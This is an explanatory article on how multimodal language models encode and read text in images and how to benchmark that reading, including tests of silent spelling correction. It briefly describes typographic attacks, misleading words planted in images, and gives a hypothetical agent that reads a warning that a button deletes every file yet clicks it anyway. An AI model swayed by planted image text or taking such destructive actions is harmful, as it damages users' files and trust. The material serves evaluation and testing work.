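# How multimodal language models read text in images, and how to test what they do with it

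## How a written word in an image reaches the language model

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that takes images and text as input and produces text. Examples include Claude, Gemini, the GPT models behind ChatGPT, and open models such as Alibaba's Qwen-VL family. People use VLMs to read receipts, road signs, medicine labels, scanned contracts and computer screens. Words in an image can also affect a model's output when nobody asked about them, which is sometimes helpful and sometimes a fault. Testing how well a model reads text, or how that text affects its other answers, requires some knowledge of what happens to a written word between the image file and the answer.

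Software read text in images long before VLMs existed. Optical character recognition (OCR) turns an image of text into machine-readable characters. A classical OCR program finds the regions that contain text, recognises the characters in each region, and outputs them as a string. *Hawkeye* (Tang and Shin, 2026), a study of blurred and distant text, describes how such programs decode each region in isolation. Context is usually used only afterwards, if at all, when a language model corrects the string without access to the image. Errors are easy to trace because anyone can read the string and check whether the program misread the page or something went wrong later.

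A VLM has no such stage. An image encoder turns the picture into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers), and a connector, usually a small network, converts them to the width the language model expects. The language model then receives them in one sequence with the typed prompt. Each of these converted vectors is called a visual token and represents a small patch of the image. The model in the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) uses SigLIP-2, a relative of the CLIP encoder discussed in a later section, as its encoder and a two-layer network as its connector. It also adds vectors from three intermediate levels of the encoder to the first three layers of the language model, which gives some finer visual detail a second path into the language model.

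The word in the image does not become a string of characters unless the model writes it out. When a user asks for a transcript, the language model generates new text from the image vectors, one token at a time. The transcript is good evidence that the model can read the word, but weaker evidence of what it did with the word in an earlier answer, because it produced that answer in a separate run and may have used the vectors differently.

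### Patches, and a letter 10 pixels high

The encoder cuts the image into square patches and turns each into one vector, called a visual token. *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?* (Baek, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of an image 294 pixels wide and 196 high, cut into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. This makes 294/14 = 21 patches across and 196/14 = 14 down, or 21 × 14 = 294 visual tokens (the match with the width is a coincidence). The encoder orders them row by row from the top left, so a horizontal word becomes a short run of neighbouring vectors, while two patches that touch vertically are 21 places apart.

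Suppose this image was originally 588 by 392 pixels and software halved its width and height before the encoder ran. At full size it had 42 × 28 = 1,176 patches, and a capital letter 10 pixels high filled about 70% of a patch's height. After halving, the letter is 5 pixels high and fills about 36%, because the patches are still 14 pixels square. If the letter was 7 pixels wide, the box around it has shrunk from 70 pixels to about 18, and a stroke one pixel wide has blended with the background into grey. The difference between an 8 and a B may have depended on two or three of the lost pixels. Because the detail is lost before encoding, a larger language model cannot recover it, though it may guess the letter from the surrounding words.

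The smallest text a model can read depends heavily on the picture. *Know When to Zoom* (Vohra and Xu, 2026) tested seven current models on images of random five-character codes, which can't be guessed from context. It defines a model's readable size as the capital-letter height at which the model returns half the codes exactly. On a canvas of 1024 by 768 pixels, every model's readable size was 6 pixels or less. The 10-pixel letter is therefore safe on a small clean image, but the 5-pixel letter is close to the limit, since Claude Sonnet 5.5 needed 4.2 pixels and Qwen3.8-27B needed 5.4.

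Tang and Shin found much the same limit on clean digital eye charts, where most models read at least 90% of characters correctly down to about 5 pixels. But in frames from handheld phone video, accuracy began to fall at about 20 pixels. They showed each model an image only once and did not allow zooming or step-by-step reasoning, so the models could do better than these figures. Even so, a threshold measured on screenshots should not be applied to photographs.

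### Resizing, tiling and merging

Services often resize an image before passing it to the encoder. Vohra and Xu worked out the limits that several commercial services apply, partly from documentation and partly from the token counts they return. The table shows how these limits affect a photograph of 4000 by 3000 pixels. The last column gives the size of a 10-pixel letter after the same scaling.

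| Model and setting | Limit | Photograph on arrival | 10-pixel letter on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, native | 2,576 pixels on the long side and 4,784 tokens | 2212 × 1659 | 5.5 pixels |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, default | 1,120 tokens | about 2,300 pixels wide (estimate) | about 5.8 pixels |
| GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, default | rejection above 30,000 patches | 4000 × 3000 | 10 pixels |
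| GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, "high" | 2,500 patches | 1824 × 1368 | 4.6 pixels |
| Qwen3.8-27B, host's default | 16,384 tokens | 4000 × 3008 | 10 pixels |

OpenAI's "high" setting delivers a smaller image than its default setting does. But the default rejects a photograph of 7680 by 4320 pixels, so the model never answers. Vohra and Xu scored rejections as wrong answers. Cutting the photographs into smaller pieces raised GPT-6.1 Sol's score on questions about small objects from 50.7% to 83.7%, because it avoided the rejections. A tester who does not log rejections separately would conclude that the model had trouble seeing small objects in the full photographs.

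On a canvas of 8000 by 6000 pixels, Sonnet 5.5 needed letters 12 pixels high, nearly three times its requirement on the small canvas, so the 10-pixel letter is now too small to read. There is fairly direct evidence that shrinking is the cause. Claude's native setting keeps 1.74 times as many pixels per side as an older, smaller limit. If shrinking were the only cause, the smallest readable size should be 1.74 times as large under the older limit. On the biggest canvas the ratio was 1.73 for Haiku and 1.78 for Sonnet, but on the next canvas down it was only about 1.55. Qwen's smallest readable size also grew from 5.4 to 9.0 pixels across canvases that its host does not shrink, so something about large images makes small print harder to read even when no pixels are lost.

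A model's reply does not always show that detail from the image was lost. In the photograph questions where it had disappeared, Gemini models gave a confident wrong answer 43% to 48% of the time, and Claude models did so 5% to 9% of the time.

Some models split an image into tiles instead of shrinking the whole image to one small size. InternVL, an open family from Shanghai AI Laboratory, fits the image to a grid of at most twelve tiles, each 448 pixels square and represented by 256 visual tokens. *Qianfan-VL* (2025) describes a similar system that adds a shrunken overview of the whole image, because the encoder processes each tile separately. A word that crosses a tile border reaches the encoder in two pieces.

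A model that tiles images does not necessarily use more tiles for a larger image. Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026) found in *Not All Error Yields to Scale* that InternVL picks its grid mainly by the shape of the image. Raising the image size from 224 to 2048 pixels left the number of tiles unchanged for 70.2% of questions. Over the same range, token counts rose at least 34-fold in the Qwen models, which resize images continuously. An experiment that enlarges text by enlarging the image may therefore change one model's input much more than another's.

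In the last reduction, called merging, the connector combines neighbouring patches into one visual token. The Qwen models merge patches two by two. According to *VTCBench* (2025), an image of 896 by 896 pixels becomes 1,024 tokens in Qwen2.5-VL, whose patches are 14 pixels wide, and 784 in Qwen3-VL, whose patches are 16 pixels wide. (The count of 294 above is before merging. A model that merges two by two would first have to resize that image slightly, because its 21 columns cannot be paired evenly.) Google's Gemma 3 merges more patches into each token. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), it averages 4,096 patch vectors into 256 tokens, each covering 56 by 56 pixels, enough for three lines of small print.

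One vector can hold information about several characters, so merging does not erase letters the way shrinking does, and token counts are a poor guide to legibility. Vohra and Xu found that Gemini 3.8 Flash could read letters 0.15 of a token high on their smallest canvas and letters just 0.06 of a token high on their largest.

### Attention heads and ablation

Once the visual tokens are in the sequence, attention heads carry information from them to the position where the language model is writing. These language models are transformers, which process the sequence in layers that each contain many heads. At each position, a head gives every earlier position a weight, then copies a mixture of their information to the current position in proportion to those weights. When a model transcribes a shop sign, some heads put their largest weight on the patches that contain the letters. Baek and colleagues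 call these OCR heads, and a later section describes how to find them.

A large attention weight shows where a head gets its information, but the rest of the model may not use that information. Ablation tests whether it does. The experimenter switches a component off, or replaces its output with an average, and runs the same questions again. If accuracy falls, the model needed the component for those questions. Any damage can lower a score a little, so Baek and colleagues also switched off equal numbers of randomly chosen heads for comparison. Unchanged accuracy is weaker evidence that the model doesn't use a component, because other heads may do the same job.

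In *VLMs Read Aloud*, Shi (2026) cut the attention from the question and answer back to the image, one layer at a time, in the 36-layer Qwen3-VL-8B. Shi also checked at which layer the vectors for an image patch begin to resemble the vocabulary entries for the words in it. About 81% of what the answer took from the image came from layers before that resemblance reached half its peak. So the model mostly answers from vectors that are not yet recognisable as words, at least with this probe.

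### How training teaches reading

A VLM learns to read through training and has no separate reading module. Training shows the model an image with accompanying text and adjusts its weights to predict that text, token by token. When the text repeats words in the image, reading them is the most reliable way to predict it. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* describes a first stage that trains only the connector, on captions, general visual knowledge and OCR examples, and later stages that train every part together. The data include 30 million images of real-world text, labelled by OCR models and an earlier Qwen model without human annotation. They also include 3 million PDFs from the web and recordings of software agents operating graphical interfaces.

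The same objective also rewards guessing text correctly from context. Tang and Shin point out that "Calories" almost always follows "Nutrition Facts", and a model that has learned this can fill in "Calories" even when the label is too blurred to read. This is useful for someone reading a medicine bottle with smart glasses, but it makes testing harder, because a correct transcript of predictable text may depend little on the pixels.

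### Directed reading and incidental text

A street photograph shows a blue van with the words "Redline Couriers" on its side. If a user asks, "What is written on the van?", the task is directed reading, since the prompt asks about the text. If another user asks, "What colour is the van?", the same words are incidental text, because the prompt neither mentions nor asks for them.

The two cases differ only in the prompt. When a model receives the image before the question, as in Shi's experiments, the visual tokens cannot depend on the question. "Redline" enters the language model in both cases, and if the second user gets the answer "red", the word probably interfered. Placing misleading words in an image to cause such an error is called a typographic attack.

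Ignoring all incidental text would not solve the problem. If a third user asks whether the van may stay there, a "No parking" sign matters even though the question doesn't mention it. The goal is selective text use, which means reading text when the task needs it and disregarding it otherwise.

### Four questions to keep apart

"Did the model read the sign?" can mean at least four things, and each needs its own test.

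1. **Is the text encoded?** The experimenter looks for information about the word in the model's internal vectors.
2. **Is it reported?** The experimenter asks for the text and compares the output with the sign.
3. **Does it change an answer?** The experimenter asks about something else, with and without the word in the image, and compares the answers.
4. **Does it change an action?** The same comparison, but of what an agent does.

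An agent here is a model that receives a screenshot or camera frame and chooses an action, such as a click, a keystroke or a turn of a robot's wheels. It then receives a new frame showing the result, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. Every frame is resized and split into patches, as described above, and most screens are full of text that the user didn't mention in the instruction.

A model can encode and report the text in an image but still fail to use it when answering a question. Shi gave Qwen3-VL-8B images of short passages with letters 15 pixels high, along with questions that the passages answer. For 84% of the questions, the model's transcript of the image contained the correct answer word for word, so the text was reported. On those questions, the model answered 66.4% correctly when it worked from its own transcript but only 55.7% when it worked from the image. The text was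 also encoded, since the probe found the correct answer's words on as many of the relevant visual tokens when the model answered wrongly as when it answered correctly. Even so, the model often answered with another name from the same passage.

Models that reason in writing before they answer showed little or none of this gap, apparently because they first quote the passage in their reasoning, which gives them the string that a VLM otherwise lacks.

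A no to one of the four questions also doesn't rule out a yes to a later one. The model that calls the blue van red doesn't report the word, but the word still changes its answer. An agent can also fail to act on what it reads. It could transcribe a warning that a button deletes every file, answer correctly when asked what the button does, and still click the button in the middle of a long task.

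## Measuring how well a model reads text it is asked to read

Whether a model reports the text in an image is the easiest of the four questions to test, because the tester knows the correct answer. The choice of score still matters a lot, because a model can copy 99.9% of the characters on an invoice correctly but get the total wrong, and that mistake barely lowers the most common scores.

### Scoring one short string

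*How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) introduces a test called PureDocBench and describes an error by GLM-OCR, a small model specialised in documents. The model transcribed the total on a bill of lading (a receipt for shipped goods) as "USD 420,370.00" instead of "USD 426,370.00".

The edit distance between two strings is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Here it is 1, since replacing one 0 with a 6 corrects the transcript. Character error rate is the edit distance divided by the length of the correct string. The correct string here has 14 characters, counting the space, so the rate is 1/14, or 7.1%.

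Normalised edit distance also divides by a length, but implementations differ in which length they use. *Infinity Parser* (2025) divides by the length of the correct string, which gives the same number as character error rate. Others divide by the length of the correct string or the model's output, whichever is longer. This keeps the result between 0 and 1, whereas character error rate can exceed 100%, for instance when a model keeps repeating a line.

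Visual question answering (VQA) accuracy compares a model's short answer with the answers of several people, usually ten. The score is the smaller of 1 and n/3, where n is the number of people who gave the model's answer. Suppose the question is "What is the total?", and eight people type "USD 426,370.00" while two type "426,370". A model scores min(1, 8/3) = 1 for the longer answer and min(1, 2/3) = 0.67 for the shorter one. GLM-OCR's reading scores 0 because nobody typed it.

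The table applies all three scores to that reading and to three other possible outputs.

| Output | Edits | Character error rate | Normalised edit distance (longer string) | VQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USD 420,370.00 | 1 | 7.1% | 0.07 | 0 |
| US$426,370 | 5 | 35.7% | 0.36 | 0 |
| 426,370 | 7 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Total: USD 426,370.00 | 7 | 50% | 0.33 | 0 |

Only the first of the four outputs has the wrong amount, yet it has the lowest error rate. VQA accuracy penalizes the wrong digit, but it also gives zero to two correct answers because no annotator used their format. And if three annotators give one answer and three give another, both answers get full marks, even if they contradict each other.

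The problem gets worse as the text gets longer. On a page of 3,000 characters, one wrong digit gives a character error rate of 0.03%, the same as one missing comma. In PureDocBench, a document model called MinerU2.5-Pro dropped "Hazelnut" from the ingredients on a photographed menu. The omission counts as only a few edits, but it could matter a lot to someone with an allergy. Gemini 3.1 Pro misread revenue growth of +11% as 112% on an unevenly lit image, although it read the same figure correctly on a clean copy and on a photograph.

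One alternative is to check specific facts. The *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (2026) describes olmOCR-Bench as a set of more than 7,000 pass/fail checks on 1,400 PDF pages. A tester with a particular use in mind can do the same on a small scale by listing the amounts, dates and names that matter, deciding which formats count as equal, and then requiring an exact match on each item.

### From TextVQA to OCRBench v2

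TextVQA, from 2019, contains questions about photographs that a model can answer only by reading something in them, such as a shop sign or a bottle label, and is scored by VQA accuracy. DocVQA, from 2021, contains questions about scanned documents. Its score is one minus the normalised edit distance between the model's answer and the correct one, set to zero when that distance is too large, so GLM-OCR's wrong total would score 0.93 out of 1.

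Neither test now separates strong models very well. Fu, Kuang and colleagues (2025) report in *OCRBench v2* that Qwen2.5-VL scored 96.4% on DocVQA, against 98.1% for people. They also point out that models can answer some questions in older text-reading datasets without seeing the image. A high DocVQA score is mostly evidence that a model reads upright pages well. When they rotated the images, InternVL3-14B's score fell from 90.9% to 35.2%.

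OCRBench v2 is meant to be a broader test. It has 10,000 question-answer pairs in English and Chinese, covering 31 scenarios and 23 tasks grouped into eight abilities. Most of the material comes from 81 existing datasets, so models may have seen some of it in training. To guard against this, OCRBench v2 also has a private set of 1,500 separately collected images. At release, most models scored below 50 out of 100, and Gemini 1.5 Pro had the best average on the private English questions, 51.6.

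In the latest edition of the official leaderboard, *ocrbench v2* (2026), from March 2026, the closed model KDL Frontier leads with 68.1. NVIDIA's open Nemotron 3 Nano Omni follows with 65.8, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview with 63.4. In Chinese, TeleMM-2.0 leads with 66.2. This edition is older than Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash, so the best current score is probably higher.

Scores differ widely between abilities, which the averages don't show. The next table gives the best score by any model for each ability on the private English questions.

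| Ability | What the model has to do | Best at release | Best in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Find the value that belongs to a field, e.g. on a form | 89.5 | 93.9 |
| Calculation | Solve maths problems shown as images, count pieces of text | 61.4 | 90.4 |
| Understanding | Answer questions whose answer is visible, classify documents | 78.8 | 85.4 |
| Spotting | Give both the text and its location | 6.6 | 80.8 |
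| Recognition | Transcribe text | 59.1 | 76.4 |
| Referring | Point to where a given text or answer is | 41.2 | 68.1 |
| Reasoning | Combine text with inference or outside knowledge | 62.3 | 65.4 |
| Parsing | Turn tables, charts and pages into structured markup | 33.3 | 40.9 |

Extraction scores are close to the ceiling, while parsing and reasoning scores have changed little since release. The top score for locating text has risen greatly, but models differ widely. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scores 80.8 on spotting, while Claude Opus 4.6 scores 7.4 and GPT-5.2 scores 2.2.

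I would not read those last two numbers as proof that the models can't locate text.

 

The leaderboard's maintainers found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B expects a different format for coordinates from the one in their standard prompt. When they changed the prompt to suit it, its spotting score on the public questions rose to 51.6, from the 1.2 that Fu and colleagues had reported. A score near zero may therefore reflect the format of the request. There is some real weakness too. In the original tests, InternVL3-14B answered 78.3% of one set of questions correctly, but the boxes it drew around the answers had an average overlap score of only 12.9%. (This score is the area that the two boxes share, divided by the area they cover together.)

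It is also hard to tell whether a low reasoning score reflects poor reading, because the questions include science problems and translation. A tester who only needs a model to pull values from forms should use the extraction score and ignore the average. Claude Opus 4.6 ranks sixteenth in English with an average of 48.4, mostly because of its low scores for locating text, but its extraction score of 92.0 is within two points of the best.

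Accuracy also depends on the kind of text. InternVL3-14B scored 79.1% on recognising common kinds of text, but only 46.7% on rarer kinds such as dot-matrix print, partly hidden words and CAPTCHAs.

### Whole pages

*OmniDocBench* (Ouyang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) tests how well a model transcribes an entire page, including its tables and formulas. It began with 981 PDF pages of nine types, from academic papers to handwritten notes. Version 1.6 has 1,651 pages, according to the *OvisOCR2 Technical Report* (2026).

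The scoring software first separates the model's output into paragraphs, tables and formulas, and pairs each with its counterpart in the correct transcript. It merges or splits paragraphs where necessary, so a model doesn't lose points for a different line break. *Youtu-Parsing-Omni* (2026) describes the scores that follow:

- Text gets a normalised edit distance.
- For formulas, the software renders both versions as images and compares the characters in them.
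- For tables, it compares the structure and contents of the two versions as trees of rows and cells.

The overall score is the average of these three, with the text distance converted so that higher is better. Reading order has a separate score that doesn't count towards the overall one, so a model can transcribe two columns in the wrong order and still do well. Models treat headers, footers, page numbers, footnotes and captions inconsistently, so the software leaves them out, and anyone who needs them has to score them separately.

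Results by page type are often more useful than the total. In tests by Ouyang and colleagues, MinerU, a pipeline of separate programs, did better than Qwen2-VL-72B on newspapers, with a text edit distance of 0.171 against 0.676. Qwen2-VL-72B did better on handwritten notes, with 0.168 against 0.984. Ouyang and colleagues attribute the model's trouble with newspapers to limits on input resolution and output length. Both systems are now old, but it is still important to test on pages that match the intended use.

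OmniDocBench is nearly saturated. Even OvisOCR2, which has only 0.8 billion parameters, scores 96.58, according to its developers. PureDocBench uses the same scoring formula on 1,475 newly generated pages, where the model scores 81.53 on clean images and 66.49 on photographs, screenshots and other recaptured copies. The new pages may be harder, or developers may have tuned their models to pages like those in OmniDocBench. We can't tell which from these scores, but 96.58 doesn't mean that the model will get 96% of an unfamiliar document right.

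PureDocBench tested 58 models on clean, digitally degraded and recaptured images, and GLM-5.3-Flash had the best average across the three, at 79.69. Every page appears in all three versions, so the scores can be compared to measure the effect of image quality. Models scored an average of 11.61 points lower on recaptured pages than on clean ones, and the ranking changed. TeleOCR came first on clean pages with 87.16 but fell to 69.08 on recaptured ones, while Gemini 3.6 Flash dropped only from 79.97 to 75.73 and rose from sixth place to first. Someone who used the clean results to choose a model for reading phone photographs of receipts would therefore pick the wrong one.

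### Text that people can read and models cannot

The benchmarks above use text meant to be read normally. Two studies instead built images that people read easily but models mostly fail on.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Visible Yet Unreadable*, made two sets of test images, one in Chinese and one in English. They took 100 four-character Chinese idioms, cut the characters in half horizontally, vertically or diagonally, and joined halves of different characters. They also split 100 eight-letter English words in two and overlaid the halves, with the first four letters in red and the last four in green, so "hardware" became a red "hard" and a green "ware" in the same place.

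Ten people reading their native language got everything right. No model got more than 5.2% of the idioms exactly right, and the best model on the English words, GPT-5, got 20%. The choice of score also matters. Qwen2-VL-7B got none of the idioms exactly right, but its average similarity to the correct answer was 24.4%, about the score for getting one character in four right.

There are reasons to be careful with these numbers. GPT-5 was the newest model in the study, and much newer ones now exist. The more detailed English prompt described the halves as "diagonally fused", which isn't how the images were made. The English prompts also told models to answer without thinking. The human result is given as 100%, without the confidence intervals described in the method section. AI systems did much of the coding and analysis, under human supervision.

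*Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (Kashkash and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models more carefully. Its dataset, DecoyBench, has 300 images, each with two texts in the same place. Thin, sharp outlines form one text and soft shading forms the other, and the two texts have matching word counts and lengths. In the paper's example, the outlines read "SORRY ROBOT" and the shading reads "HAPPY HUMAN".

They showed the images to ten people at 512 by 512 pixels and at 64 by 64 pixels, with two people reading each image. They also gave the images to six models from the GPT-5.6, Gemini and Claude families. One prompt just asked for all the text. Another explained that there were two layers and told the model to read the outlines first, then ignore them and read the shading. The table shows how often readers got a whole text exactly right.

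| Reader | Outlines, 512 pixels | Shading, 512 pixels | Outlines, 64 pixels | Shading, 64 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99.7% | 96.3% | 0% | 98.7% |
| Models, plain prompt | 80.3–98.7% | 0% | 0% | 93.7–100% |
| Models, explained layers | 94.0–99.7% | 0–1.0% | 0% | 95.0–100% |

People read both layers correctly in 96.0% of the large images. The models read the outlines about as well as people did but almost never read the shading, even when the prompt told them it was there. When the prompt explained the layers, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite returned 1.99 texts per image, up from 1.09, but the second text was usually wrong and often had nothing to do with the image. A test that only counted texts would have scored this as an improvement. Claude Sonnet 5 almost always returned just one text.

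### Can resolution or training data explain the failures?

A shortage of pixels can't explain the DecoyBench result. The small images are shrunken copies of the large ones, so the large ones contain everything the models needed to read the shading. At 512 pixels, the large images are also well below the size at which the services described earlier start shrinking images.

İncidelen and colleagues suggest that models favour sharp detail when it competes with soft detail. The results fit that explanation, but shrinking an image both removes the sharp outlines and fits each shaded letter into far fewer patches. Perhaps models struggle with any large, blurry letter that spreads over many patches, with or without outlines on top. Showing the shading alone at 512 pixels would help decide between these explanations, but the study didn't include that test.

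The comparison with humans is also not quite even. People had unlimited time and could squint or step back from the screen, which blurs the outlines much as shrinking the image does. The models got one image at one size. A model that can run code could shrink the image itself, or a developer could send both sizes. Judging by the table, a model with both sizes could probably read both texts, although nobody in the study tried this.

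Training data could explain much of the problem, since few ordinary images have two words in the same place. Zhang and colleagues argue that the problem is structural. They say people expect characters to consist of parts and can reassemble them, while models lack this expectation and may not gain it from scaling alone. But their experiment tested only finished models, so it doesn't separate a limit of the architecture from a gap in the training data. A better test would train an open model on overlaid words in a few fonts, then try it on new words in new fonts. If a little training fixed the problem, the architecture probably wasn't the cause.

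The DecoyBench results support a narrower conclusion. The models can recognise both outlined and shaded letters, at least at the right size, but they fail to work out which marks belong together when two letters share the same space. They sometimes got a few shaded letters right and filled in the rest with plausible ones, so at least some information about the shading reached the output. Neither study looked inside the models, which may still encode text they don't report.

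It is also unclear how much this matters for ordinary documents. Stamps and watermarks put one text over another, but usually with more contrast. On OmniDocBench, Qwen2-VL-72B's edit distance was 0.172 on watermarked pages and 0.084 on pages with no special problems. GPT-4o's barely differed, at 0.195 and 0.186. The two sets contain different pages, so the comparison is rough.

### A procedure for testing directed reading

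1. Collect images from the intended use, or make them with the same fonts, letter heights, resolution and image quality. If users will send phone photographs, test phone photographs. Include some strings that a model can't guess from context, such as serial numbers, because models sometimes silently correct misspelt text.
2. Decide which mistakes matter before running the test. Require exact matches for amounts, dates and names, and use character error rate for the rest. State which length it divides by and how the scoring treats spaces, capitals and punctuation.
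3. Run the questions once without the images. Any that the model still answers correctly say little about its reading.
4. Try at least two prompts, including the output format that the model's developer recommends. Log rejected images separately from wrong answers.
5. Ask at least two people to read each image at the size the model receives, with the same instructions and permission to leave unreadable text blank. Note whether they could zoom or step back, and whether the model had tools that let it do the same.
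6. Report the font, the letter height in pixels, the image size before and after any resizing, the prompt, the model version and the human score. Give results for each type of image as well as the average.

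## Testing whether a model copies text or corrects it

Most test pages contain correctly spelled text. On such a page, a model that copies the letters and a model that writes the word it expects produce the same transcript, so a perfect score doesn't show which the model did. Testing for the difference requires misspelled text. In *When Semantics Mislead Vision*, Liu, Shu and colleagues (2025) edited signs so that "MOTEL" became "MMOTEL" and "PULL" became "PULLa". Models still answered "MOTEL" and "PULL".

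A VLM predicts each token from both the image and the words it has already written. Suppose a letter contains the misspelling "recieved", the pixels fit "recieved" 50 times better than "received", and people write "received" 1,000 times for every "recieved". The combined odds are then 1,000 to 50, or 20 to 1, in favour of "received", even though the page says "recieved". These numbers are invented and a VLM doesn't do this calculation explicitly, but training on ordinary text rewards predictions that combine the two kinds of evidence in much the same way.

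If this is right, models should guess more when they get less visual detail. *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (Liang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-OCR, which can compress a page into different numbers of visual tokens. Shuffling the letters in 10% of the words lowered the model's precision by 3.9 points in the mode with the most tokens and by 11.3 points in the mode with the fewest. In one example, the model turned "ayreadl" into "already", but it also turned "eepetadr", a scramble of "repeated", into "expected".

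### The perturb-and-transcribe test

1. Start from typed text, introduce known errors, and keep the altered version as the correct answer.
2. Render the original and the altered text as images in the same font, large enough for a person to read every letter.
3. Ask for a literal transcript of each image, several times.
4. Sort the altered words into those the model preserved, corrected or replaced with something else. Count changes to the other words separately.

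A tester starts with the line "Dr Harmon repeated the blood test before surgery on Friday." The tester scrambles the letters in four words and renders "Dr Hramon repaeted the blood test beofre surgrey on Friday." as an image. Suppose the model returns "Dr Harmon reported the blood tests beofre surgery on Friday."

| Original | In the image | Transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmon | Hramon | Harmon | Corrected |
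| repeated | repaeted | reported | Replaced |
| before | beofre | beofre | Preserved |
| surgery | surgrey | surgery | Corrected |
| test | test | tests | Untouched word changed |

Four of the ten words in the transcript differ from the image, but only three differ from the original line, because the two corrections match the original and the one faithfully copied misspelling doesn't. The transcript of the clean image is a control. If the model writes "tests" there too, the misspellings didn't cause that mistake.

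### Fifteen systems on altered pages

In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026), Lee, Ak and colleagues at Amazon ran this test on eight general VLMs, five VLMs specialised in OCR, and two classical OCR programs, Tesseract and docTR. They used 1,455 single pages of web text in English, Chinese and Korean, and changed about 5% of the characters on each page. They scrambled the inner letters of some words ("standard" became "sdanartd"), swapped letters for similar-looking ones ("stsndord"), or replaced every letter of a word at random ("xkpmewqi"). They asked the general VLMs for all the text and didn't mention errors, so the results show what these models do by default.

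The table gives the rise in word error rate (edit distance counted in words) on the English pages, in percentage points. The last column gives the share of a system's errors on scrambled words in which it wrote the original word.

| System | Scrambled | Look-alikes | Random | Errors that restored the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| docTR (classical) | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0% |
| Tesseract (classical) | 0.17 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0% |
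| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.13 | 0.23 | −0.01 | 0% |
| MinerU2.5-Pro (OCR VLM) | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.10 | 16.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.97 | 1.65 | 0.68 | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.98 | 0.59 | 24.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.29 | 1.95 | 0.81 | 27.4% |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 (OCR VLM) | 3.19 | 1.70 | 0.64 | 7.9% |
| olmOCR-2-7B (OCR VLM) | 3.42 | 2.48 | 0.76 | 58.6% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 6.90 | 6.77 | 3.21 | 46.4% |

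The last column shows how often a model restored the original word when it got a scrambled word wrong. Lee and colleagues sometimes describe it incorrectly as the share of altered words that a model rewrites, and they mention a maximum of 65% that doesn't appear in their table. Because olmOCR got only 4.81% of the scrambled words wrong and restored the original in 58.6% of those cases, it silently corrected about 2.8% of all scrambled words. An average English page had about 44 scrambled words among 599, so this is roughly one silent correction per page.

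The systems also made different kinds of mistakes. Most of olmOCR's mistakes on scrambled words were corrections, while 63% of GPT-5.4-mini's were misreadings within two edits of the word in the image. PaddleOCR-VL's error rate rose almost as much as olmOCR's, but it rarely restored the original word, and about 40% of its mistakes resembled neither the scrambled word nor the original. A rise in the error rate therefore doesn't measure how often a system corrects words, so the tester has to sort the errors by type.

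Most of the extra errors were in words that nobody had altered. olmOCR's error rate on these words was 3.76% on the scrambled pages, compared with 0.42% for all words on the clean pages. On average, a scrambled page had about 21 errors in unaltered words and two in scrambled words. The errors in unaltered words can't be spelling corrections, since there was nothing to correct, but the rates alone don't show whether the model skipped lines, lost its place or changed a phrase to fit a scrambled word.

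Classical OCR's advantage is clearest in English. In Korean, Tesseract got 40.1% of words wrong even on clean pages, and random letters raised its error rate by 3.59 points, a larger increase than any VLM had. In Chinese, Qwen3-VL-4B did no worse on altered pages than on clean ones.

Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026), in *Reading or Guessing?*, found a larger gap in Ancient Greek and Arabic. When they altered characters as heavily as their test allowed, the median character error rates of five VLMs rose by 10.6 to 42.5 points, while those of two classical programs rose by 2.5 to 6.1 points. Changing the order of the words had little effect. They caution that unfamiliar strings may simply be harder for a VLM to write, so a higher error rate doesn't prove that the model repaired the text. They also compared the probabilities three models gave each Greek token with and without the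 image. When olmOCR substituted a whole word, that word tended to remain likely without the image, which suggests that the model was guessing. Qwen3-VL-8B's substitutions depended more on the image, so similar-looking mistakes may have different causes.

### Which words a model restores

To see what happens inside a model, Lee and colleagues highlighted one word on each English page in yellow and asked Qwen3-VL-4B to read it. The model restored the original word for 4.9% of scrambled words and 6.0% of words with look-alike letters. It never did so for random strings, which leave no obvious word to restore.

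Lee and colleagues then compared the model's internal vectors for the original and altered versions of each word. Of the 20 scrambled words that the model restored, 19 were in the quarter of cases where the two vectors were most alike in the last layer. In several layers, the model gave more attention to the patches of the altered letters than to those of the original word, so it didn't ignore the altered letters. All 20 restored words had seven letters or fewer, but 20 cases are too few to establish the sharp cut-off at eight letters that Lee and colleagues describe.

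Sometimes the model answered with a different word from the page, such as "likability" when the highlighted name was "Meryl". Lee and colleagues attribute this to the altered letters. But the model gave an unrelated answer for about 4% of altered words and 2.8% of unaltered ones, so it may often just have failed to find the highlighted word.

### Do larger models, newer models or stricter prompts help?

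Larger models don't consistently do better or worse. Averaged over the three kinds of alteration, Qwen3.5's error rate rose by 1.6 points at 0.8 billion parameters, 0.8 points at 2 billion, and 1.2 to 1.3 points at sizes from 4 to 27 billion. Among the Qwen3-VL models, the one with 2 billion parameters had the smallest rise and the one with 4 billion had the largest. These tests measured all errors, so they don't directly show whether larger models correct text more often.

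The newer model did better in both families where a comparison is possible. Gemini 3 Flash restored no scrambled words and had much smaller increases in error than Gemini 2.5 Flash. Qwen3.5-4B also improved on Qwen3-VL-4B, but by less. Two pairs of models aren't enough to establish a trend, and the study didn't include the largest commercial models.

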